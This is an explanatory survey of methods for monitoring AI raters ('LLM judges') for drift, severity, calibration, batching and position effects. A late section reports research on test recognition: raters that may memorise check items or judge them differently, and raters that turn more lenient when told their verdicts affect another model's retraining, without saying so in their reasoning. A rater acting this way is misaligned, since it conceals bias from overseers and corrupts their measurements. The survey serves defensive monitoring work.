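A rater can also change without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 online model services for more than four months, and tracked the probabilities each model gave to possible first words of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, but none on OpenAI's 19. No provider confirmed a particular change. The method can't tell a new model from new hardware or software, so some of these changes may have had little effect on scores.

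### Why fixed anchors separate the causes

The company can separate the two causes by having the rater rescore a human-labelled anchor set. A decline in the chatbot can't affect the anchors' scores, because the answers in the set are old ones. Suppose the rater has always given the anchors an average of 70, and a stricter prompt takes 6 points off every score:

| What changed | Average on new answers | Average on anchors |
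|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 70 |
| The chatbot got worse | 74 | 70 |
| The rater became stricter | 74 | 64 |
| Both | 68 | 64 |

The company could detect the change without human labels by comparing the rater's old and new scores. The labels show which scores are closer to people's. If people gave the anchors an average of 66, the rater used to be 4 points too generous and is now 2 points too strict.

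### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this idea into a continuous monitor. A cheap model scores every answer, and a stronger one, the rater the company trusts, scores a random 30% of them. The monitor combines the two sets of scores using a form of prediction-powered inference. It raises a system alarm if quality falls on any scoring criterion within any topic.

Li sets aside 200 human-rated anchors before monitoring starts. At every fifth answer, the strong model also rescores one anchor, chosen at random. With all scores between 0 and 1, the gap between the model and people is

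g = (model's score − human score + 1) / 2

Adding 1 and halving keeps g between 0 and 1. If people gave an anchor 0.75 and the model gives it 0.85, g is 0.55. If a stricter prompt lowers the model's score to 0.65, g falls to 0.45. The baseline, q, is the average gap over all the anchors before monitoring starts.

Li then measures the evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets that the rater has become stricter. Each rescored anchor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

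1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier anchors. If q is 0.55 and λ is 1, a gap of 0.45 multiplies the wealth by 1.10, and a gap of 0.60 multiplies it by 0.95. A second gambler bets that the rater has become more lenient.

If the rater hasn't changed, g averages q and the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains that no betting strategy can reliably make money in a fair game. If the rater has become stricter, the gains compound. At a typical gain of 5% per anchor, the gambler passes $100 after 95 anchors, or 475 answers.

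The company can check the gambler's wealth as often as it likes, because in a fair game the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1%. If it were 2%, a gambler who always stopped on reaching $100 would end with at least $2 on average, so the game wouldn't be fair. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) states that this limit holds however long the game goes on. Li's monitor for chatbot answers has ten gamblers, two for each of five scoring criteria, and raises an anchor alarm when any of them reaches $100. Since the limit is 1% for each gambler, the chance of a false anchor alarm is at most 10% over the whole monitoring period.

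### Deciding between the system and the rater

A stricter rater lowers the scores of both new answers and anchors, so it can set off the system alarm before enough anchor evidence has built up. Li therefore allows a waiting period, 300 answers in the main version. If the anchor alarm sounds before the system alarm or within 300 answers after it, Li concludes that the rater changed. If only the system alarm has sounded by the end of that period, Li concludes that the system changed.

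Li tested the rule on simulated streams of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300. The items came from public collections of rated chatbot answers and summaries.

| Change in the rater | Correct on chatbot answers | Correct on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New version (Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

With no change at all, the rule wrongly blamed the rater in 2 of 60 runs on each collection.

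The new version of the rater was more lenient and the system alarm responds only to falling scores, so there was little risk of wrongly attributing the change to the system. The shift, at most 0.07, was hard to detect and took a median of 498 chatbot answers to find. With only 50 anchors and one rescore every 20 answers, the monitor detected it in 4 of 60 runs.

The stricter prompt is a better test of the rule because it did lower scores. In all ten mistakes on chatbot answers, the rule attributed the change to the system. With a waiting period of only 50 answers, there were 29 mistakes. In half of the 120 runs the system had also declined, and Li counts "the rater changed" as correct in those runs. A company that gets this verdict still has to check whether its product also got worse.

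These runs repeat one version change and one prompt change on different random streams. The monitor detects those two changes reliably, but the runs don't measure what share of future changes it would catch. It caught 41 of 60 real declines in the system on chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on summaries. The whole arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the strong model score every answer.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

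According to Li, the usual alternative is to compare the latest anchor gaps with the baseline each time a new score arrives, using an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. On streams where nothing had changed, this method raised a false alarm 75% of the time for chatbot answers and 67% for summaries.

A 5% test has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm if the company looks once, at a time it chose in advance. Each further look adds another chance of a false alarm, and twenty independent looks would give a 64% chance of at least one. Successive looks share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly than that, but each of Li's streams had 240 anchor scores, which leaves room for many looks. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who keeps testing until the result is significant is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

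An alarm from the repeated test was little evidence that the version had changed. The test raised an alarm in all 60 streams of chatbot answers with a change, but 16 of those alarms came before the change. It also raised an alarm in 45 of 60 unchanged streams. Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, an older method for detecting changes, and set its threshold using streams with no change. False alarms fell to 8%, but the test detected the new version only 8% of the time.

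### Changes that an average misses

Li's gamblers bet on the average gap over all the anchors, so they can miss a change in one topic. If a rater becomes 0.20 stricter on programming questions, which make up a tenth of the anchors, the average moves by only 0.02. A "system" verdict can also mislead, because harder questions from users lower the scores of new answers without affecting the anchors. The company can check for this by having the old and new chatbots answer the same questions.

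An average can also stay level while individual scores change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. Repeating the comparison with the same instructions moved the overall score by about one point out of 100 but changed the outcome on 21% of prompts. New instructions that put accuracy first changed 27% of outcomes, but the overall score moved by only half a point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

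Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a more serious failure when they had old and new versions of three openly downloadable models score machine-learning research proposals. The new Mistral model gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, though its written comments were still specific to each one. 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The new Gemma model was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could restore the old scores.

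Zhang and Yang therefore propose three checks before a new version goes into use, which took about 200 calls with their 48 anchors:

| Check on the anchors | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|
| Do more than half the items get the same score, or do good and bad items get similar scores? | Don't use the new version |
| Does the new version's ranking differ from the old one's by more than two runs of the same version differ? | Keep the old version, or rescore everything with the new one |
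| Do more than 10% of items cross the pass mark? | Recalibrate the scores |

Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing some of their data. They then applied the thresholds to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and the checks indicated that recalibration was needed. Recalibration reduced the share of ordinary proposals that crossed the pass mark from 33% to 19%. Before recalibration, only 12.5% of the anchors had crossed it, so the anchors understated the problem. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the problem because they shifted almost three times as much as ordinary proposals.

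### How much severity varies

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured severity in 12 model raters on 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has a 1,000-point scale, and 1,400 were in English. Each model scored every essay three times, except for one that scored only the Portuguese essays.

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below. Yet all the models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two raters give high and low scores to the same essays. Subtracting 200 points from all of one rater's scores doesn't change it, so a company that chooses raters by correlation won't find out how severe they are.

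Trained humans' average scores were much closer together. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven raters will naturally spread out more than two, but the models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large. The Portuguese human scores came from practice websites that don't say who marked each essay, so the 189-point figure depends on an uncertain standard, though the 219-point spread between models doesn't depend on the human scores.

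Severity also depended on the task. On two of the four English essay sets, the models were stricter with good essays than with weak ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the opposite. Rewording the Portuguese instructions barely changed the models' order from lenient to strict, but rewording the English ones changed it considerably. A correction measured with one set of instructions may therefore be wrong for another.

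All five version comparisons showed a shift larger than chance would explain:

| Version change | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its pupils' average score would fall by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. It is hard to predict whether the next update will raise or lower scores, since one Sonnet update raised them and the following one lowered them sharply.

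### Calibration and a small monitor

The simplest remedy is to measure the model's average error on anchor essays scored by humans and subtract it from every score. Without calibration, the models' typical error on other essays was 191 points. It fell to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Stretching or compressing the scale as well brought it to 154. Most of the gain came from the first 10 anchors because an average can be estimated from a few essays. The remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting an average can't fix.

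Calibration matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheap models, failed 56% of all essays when their human scores were high enough to pass. Calibrating it with 100 anchors reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed. That left about a quarter of essays on the wrong side of the mark, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of these models should make pass/fail decisions alone.

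To detect a new version, Sunkavalli has the old and new models score the same essays and tests the average difference in scores. For four of the five shifts, 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detection. The fifth, a 19-point shift in Opus, needed about 100 essays.

Scoring an essay several times and averaging the scores makes the result more stable but not more accurate. If a model scores essays 133 points too low, the average of three of its scores will still be about 133 points too low. Sunkavalli's figures imply that averaging three scores instead of using one removes only about 13% of the variance between models' scores for the same essay, because most of that variance comes from lasting differences between the models. Nine of the 12 models were already consistent enough with a single score. A hypothesis that the models would be as accurate as a second trained human failed, because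 even the best model was that accurate on only one of the four English sets.

Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses before collecting the data, and others failed too. One was that an update would change severity but not agreement with human scores. Agreement also changed in four of the five comparisons, so a company that tracks agreement may notice an update. But tracking agreement is less sensitive than comparing average scores, and it doesn't show whether the new version is stricter or more lenient.

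Another hypothesis was that removing differences in severity would change how models ranked by agreement with people. Some neighbouring models swapped places, but chance could explain the swaps. The test could detect only large effects, so severity may still matter when two models have similar agreement with people.

Halo is the tendency for an overall impression to influence the marks for separate skills. The models first seemed to show slightly more of it than trained humans, but a later comparison on the same essays found no sign of this, so the question is unresolved. Asking for each skill's mark in a separate call roughly halved the effect.

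### A monitoring procedure

These results suggest the following routine for a company that relies on a model rater:

1. **Build the set.** Collect about 200 recent items that cover every important topic and level of quality, and have people label them. Run the current rater on all of them several times. This gives a steadier baseline and shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Repeat it for each new version, because *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts changed on a rerun 5% of the time for one version of Claude Sonnet and 15% for the next.
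2. **Test planned changes.** Before adopting a new version or prompt, have the old and new raters score the same anchors. Check for bunched scores and changes in ranking as well as a shift in the average. Zhang and Yang suggest at least 24 anchors, but small shifts need more.
3. **Watch for unannounced changes.** Fix the rater's version if the provider allows it, and rescore one anchor for every five ordinary items using the betting method. Chauvin and colleagues' one-letter test can give an earlier warning for about 14 cents a year, where the provider reveals word probabilities.
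4. **Investigate alarms at once.** When scores fall, rescore the whole anchor set without waiting for 300 more answers. At the prices Li used, 200 anchors cost about 31 cents.
5. **Recalibrate after a change.** Use 30 to 100 human-labelled anchors to correct the average, and measure sensitivity and specificity again if the company uses them. Then rescore recent work with one version of the rater, to see whether the system also changed.

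For a single planned comparison, the number of anchors needed for an 80% chance of detecting a shift is roughly

n = 8 × (s / d)²

where d is the smallest shift that matters and s is the standard deviation of the change in each anchor's score. In Sunkavalli's comparisons, s ranged from 47 to 104 points. If s is 47, a 19-point shift takes about 50 anchors, and doubling that makes detection nearly certain.

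Yes-or-no verdicts need many more anchors. Suppose a new version changes 8% of verdicts from harmless to harmful and 3% from harmful to harmless. Detecting this net shift of 5 percentage points takes about 340 anchors, so neither the 20-essay monitor nor the 200-item set would be enough.

Sunkavalli's test is designed for one known version change. A company that ran it every week at the 5% level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Using a 0.1% level would reduce this to about 5%, but each test would need a little over twice as many anchors. With the betting method, the company doesn't have to decide in advance how often to check.

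### When anchors get old

People's standards change, so old human labels can become a poor guide to current opinion. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracked votes on 18 unchanged chatbots. The share of "both answers are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise was 1.4 percentage points a month. At that rate, year-old labels would understate current dissatisfaction by about 17 points. Standards can also loosen. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), ratings rose by 0.44 points for a research idea that people saw repeatedly.

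A company can detect that a rater has changed even if its labels are old, because it compares the rater's scores before and after the change with the same labels. But if people have become more demanding and a new version of the rater matches their stricter standards, the old labels will make the better rater look too strict. Calibrating against those labels would then make its scores worse, so the company should have people relabel some of the anchors before recalibrating.

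Anchors may also stop resembling current work. A rater can score old answers as before but judge newer ones badly, perhaps because they are longer or their mistakes are harder to spot. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most raters trained on one generation of models' answers had difficulty with answers from later models. Rescoring old anchors would not reveal this, so people also need to label a fresh random sample of current work.

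Replacing all the anchors at once would break the comparison with earlier scores. A company can instead replace some of them every few months, after having the same version of the rater score both the old and new anchors. Li leaves open how often to do this. The right interval depends on how quickly the product and people's expectations change, and the fresh human labels provide evidence of both.

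## Feedback, effort and test recognition in model raters

Rescoring anchors shows whether a model rater has changed, but doesn't improve it. A human labeller who sees a correction may avoid the same mistake on the next item. A model's verdicts, however, depend on weights that are set in training and stay fixed while it works, so it will tend to repeat the mistake until someone revises its instructions, adds examples or retrains it. Raters with a memory are a partial exception. You et al. describe some that store findings from past evaluations and look them up later, so a correction can carry over if the system saves it.

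### Revising instructions against labelled items

The usual way to improve a rater's prompt is to test it on items that people have labelled. Someone reads the rater's mistakes and looks for a pattern, such as harmless medical advice that it keeps marking as harmful. They add a rule or an example to the prompt, run the rater again and keep the change if accuracy rises. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), adding seven examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 4.5 points.

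Revising a prompt can also change the kind of mistakes a rater makes without much changing their number. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check answers to 600 difficult exam questions against the correct answers. With a minimal prompt, 81% of the models' mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct. With long instructions and more examples, this fell to 52%, but accuracy hardly changed. Anyone revising a prompt should count wrong answers that were passed separately from correct answers that were failed.

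The prompt may overfit these items. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on the same 50 items, and each prompt is really 80% accurate. If their errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 90% by luck. Real prompts share many errors, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but the best score still tends to be too high. A rule that fixes one odd item can also make the rater worse on others.

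A rater's prompt can be tested fairly on a held-out set of labelled items that nobody used while revising it. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) used 50 samples to develop its rater's instructions and 50 others to test them. On the test samples, the rater judged 92% of short answers and 94% of long ones correctly. If someone edits the prompt because of the test result, the next version needs new items.

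### Revising without known answers

Many people skip the labelled items and instead read some of the model's labels, edit the prompt and repeat until the results look right. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested this with 20 people, nearly all graduate students. They knew language models well, but most had never used them to label data. Each person wrote a prompt telling GPT-4o how to rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale, then revised it at least four times (4.75 on average). Afterwards, each person labelled 50 other tweets by hand, and the researchers compared that person's labels with the model's.

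After four revisions, accuracy had risen for 9 people, fallen for 10 and stayed the same for 1. The average went from 54.2% to 55.3%. This is roughly what would happen if the revisions had no consistent effect. The researchers also varied how many tweets people saw in each round and whether they could read the model's explanations:

| Group | Accuracy of first prompt | Accuracy after four revisions | People who improved |
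|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tweets per round | 52.0% | 53.6% | 6 of 10 |
| 10 tweets per round | 56.4% | 57.0% | 3 of 10 |
| Explanations shown | 59.0% | 56.3% | 2 of 8 |
| No explanations | 51.0% | 54.7% | 7 of 12 |

*Each person appears in two rows.*

Seeing more tweets may have helped, since a pattern is easier to spot in 50 labels than in 10. The explanations may have done harm. People who read them changed their rules less, and their own final labels were more alike, which suggests they had adopted some of the model's opinions. But the groups were small, and a single tweet changes a person's score by two points. The groups in which fewer people improved had started with higher scores, so part of the difference could be due to lucky early scores that weren't repeated.

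A program that rewrites prompts automatically also performed poorly, because participants had confirmed too few labels for it to learn from. He et al. recommend labelling at least a small set by hand before starting.

### Long inputs and reasoning time

Model raters have no direct equivalent of human fatigue. Separate calls don't affect each other, so a model rater treats the thousandth item the same as the first. Some verdicts still vary at random. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, two raters gave mixed verdicts on about 21% and 7.5% of items across repeated identical calls. An effect of length, order or reasoning has to be larger than this random variation to matter.

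Long inputs can reduce accuracy, particularly in small models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested raters on pairs of answers with long background texts. GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time at both 4,000 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word) and 64,000. Kev-4B, a small typed decision model, returns a probability for each option without writing any text. It was right 78% of the time at 4,000 tokens but only about 58% at 8,000, which is not far above guessing.

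Longer answers aren't always harder to judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong models on six datasets. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets, peaked at fairly short outputs on a fourth, and rose with length for some models on a fifth. Scoring items separately can't remove a length effect when the item itself is long. The operator can use a stronger model or send only the relevant passages, though selecting passages may leave out evidence that the verdict depends on.

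Operators can also set how much a model reasons before it answers, but the benefit of more reasoning varies widely. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points, more than twice the gain from the seven examples, and used less computing. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that larger models gained less from reasoning. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), more reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the reference grades from 72% to 84%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 84% while its cost quadrupled.

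Vaugrante and Hagendorff found no difference in accuracy between low and medium reasoning effort, perhaps because their raters had the correct answers and only needed to compare. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), more reasoning generally made GPT-5.6 raters better at assessing computer-using agents, but it made two of the three versions worse at judging whether a goal was feasible. It makes sense to try several effort settings on labelled items and then keep the chosen one fixed.

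### Many items in one call

Putting many items in one prompt saves money because the operator sends the instructions only once. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets with expert labels. Six stayed within two points of their single-item accuracy with up to 100 tweets per prompt, at less than a fifth of the cost. Two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points with 250 or more tweets per prompt.

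Stable accuracy can hide many changed verdicts, however. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had models judge 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches:

| Task | Model size (billions of weights) | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments and short exam answers | 4–9 | 11–22% |
| Harmful comments and short exam answers | 14–32 | 6–15% |
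| Star ratings of reviews | 4–9 | 3–4% |

For the smaller models on the harder tasks, trivial changes to the prompt, such as rewording the instructions, altered at most 8% of decisions. Accuracy hardly changed because new mistakes replaced old ones. Suppose a rater is wrong on 25% of items both before and after a prompt change, but only 18% of items are wrong both times. Then 7% of items are wrong only before the change and 7% only after, so 14% of its decisions differ.

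A model rating a batch of 25 items has already processed the other 24 items and its own 11 earlier verdicts when it writes its verdict on the twelfth. When Xie and Alanwar edited batches partway through, replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts with the other batch's changed 9% to 26%.

Batching can also make a rater more lenient or stricter overall. Google's Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them one at a time but 31% in batches. An operator who measures sensitivity and specificity on single items therefore can't safely use them to correct totals from batched work. The other items in a batch can also change the verdict on a check item, and the check item can change the verdicts on them.

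Giving each item its own call completely removes the influence of other items, whereas a majority vote over nine different orders of the same batch still left more than half of the changed decisions. Separate calls used to be much more expensive, but some providers now charge a tenth or less of the normal price for instructions stored from an earlier call. If the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each item takes 100, a separate call costs as much as 2,100 ordinary input tokens without this discount and 300 with it, compared with 180 per item in a batch of 25.

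Batching is still reasonable for clear-cut items like star ratings. Separate verdicts aren't always more accurate. When the majority verdict from fifteen batches differed from the separate one, the batched verdict was right more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. The advantage of separate calls is that a student's grade can't depend on which other students' answers are in the same prompt.

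Asking several questions about one item at once causes a similar problem. Pipal and colleagues found that asking up to ten questions together made little difference for seven of the eight models, but 25 questions lowered those models' scores by 1.6 to 6.1 points. Four-question prompts padded to the same length did as well as short ones, so the loss came from the number of questions. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging several criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, most of all for the smaller of the two raters. Making a separate call for each question avoids this but costs more.

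### The order of two answers

Separate calls can't remove the effect of order within a pair, because one answer has to come first. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 raters on each pair in both orders. A rater with no preference for a position would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that. Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away, although it gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test.

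The newest language models are generally less affected by the order of the answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five models from 2026, after allowing for verdicts that change when the same comparison is simply repeated. For two older OpenAI models, it changed 37 and 21 in 100. All eight typed decision models in the study were biased, and the problem also persists in some language models. On a collection of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second answer in both orders for 794 pairs, and the first answer in both orders for only one.

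The remedy for position bias is to present each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the original verdict matched the reference answer 47% to 51% of the time when swapping the order changed it, compared with 60% to 69% when it stayed the same. An operator can treat pairs whose verdicts change as ties or send them to a person. With typed decision models, averaging the probabilities from both orders removes the position bias.

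### When a check must stay hidden

Unlike a human labeller, a model with fixed weights and no stored memory can't remember check items or pass on the answers, so an operator can reuse the same items thousands of times. Hiding them still matters if the model may have learned the answers in training, or if it can tell check items from ordinary work and judges them differently.

A model rater's training data may include the answers to check items if the items are public or the provider trains on customers' prompts. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own public test items. A rater that has learned the answers will look more accurate than it is on new work. The safest checks are recent items that the operator has never published, sent through a service that doesn't train on them. If the rater has a memory, the operator should also keep the correct answers out of it.

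Research on test recognition mostly concerns models that are being evaluated themselves. Some of these models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) and *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) use model raters to find such remarks. These papers measure recognition by the model under test, so they don't show whether a rater can recognise check items.

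Some evidence suggests that raters respond to information about the purpose of their work. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told three raters that their verdicts would have consequences for the model they were judging, such as retraining or release. The raters usually became more lenient. In the largest shift, the share of borderline answers that one rater marked unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in that rater's written reasoning, so reading it would not have exposed the problem. The raters were older models, and they were told the stakes outright rather than having to work out that an item was a check.

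Operators should send checks with the same instructions and format as ordinary items. They can also choose some checks after the rater has finished, by having people label a random sample of its ordinary work. The rater can't have recognised these items as checks, because nobody had yet selected them. If the rater does much better on the prepared checks than on equally difficult items from this sample, it may have learned the answers or recognised that it was being tested.

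### Training a rater on check items

A bonus can't motivate a model, as He and colleagues note, but a developer can train it by rewarding each verdict that matches the human label. Training adjusts the model's weights to make such verdicts more likely. The model may learn to judge better in general, but it gets the same reward for memorising the items or relying on a shortcut, such as answer length, that happens to predict their labels.

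A model rater's score on check items it was trained on is weak evidence of its accuracy on new work. In the earlier worked example, the standard correction reduced a rater's 30% of flagged answers to 14%, using a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If that rater scored 98% and 96% on the items it trained on, correcting with those rates would give 28%, double the earlier estimate. Using the same items for training and monitoring could also hide drift, because a retrained rater might match the labels on those items perfectly while becoming stricter on everything else.

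A developer needs one set of items for training or prompt revision, another for choosing between versions, and a third for monitoring. Close copies have to stay in the same set. For example, if a buyer makes ten checks by planting different errors in one approved answer, training on five of them may give away the other five. Anyone who adds a monitoring item to the training data or uses it as an example in the prompt should remove it from the monitoring set.

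Keeping the sets separate doesn't protect against a bias that all the labels share, such as a preference for long answers. Experts who know about the bias need to label some of the monitoring items independently.

Developers who use the rater's verdicts to train a chatbot also need to add new answers to the monitoring set, because that training can make the rater's mistakes more common in new answers even if its accuracy on the old ones stays the same.
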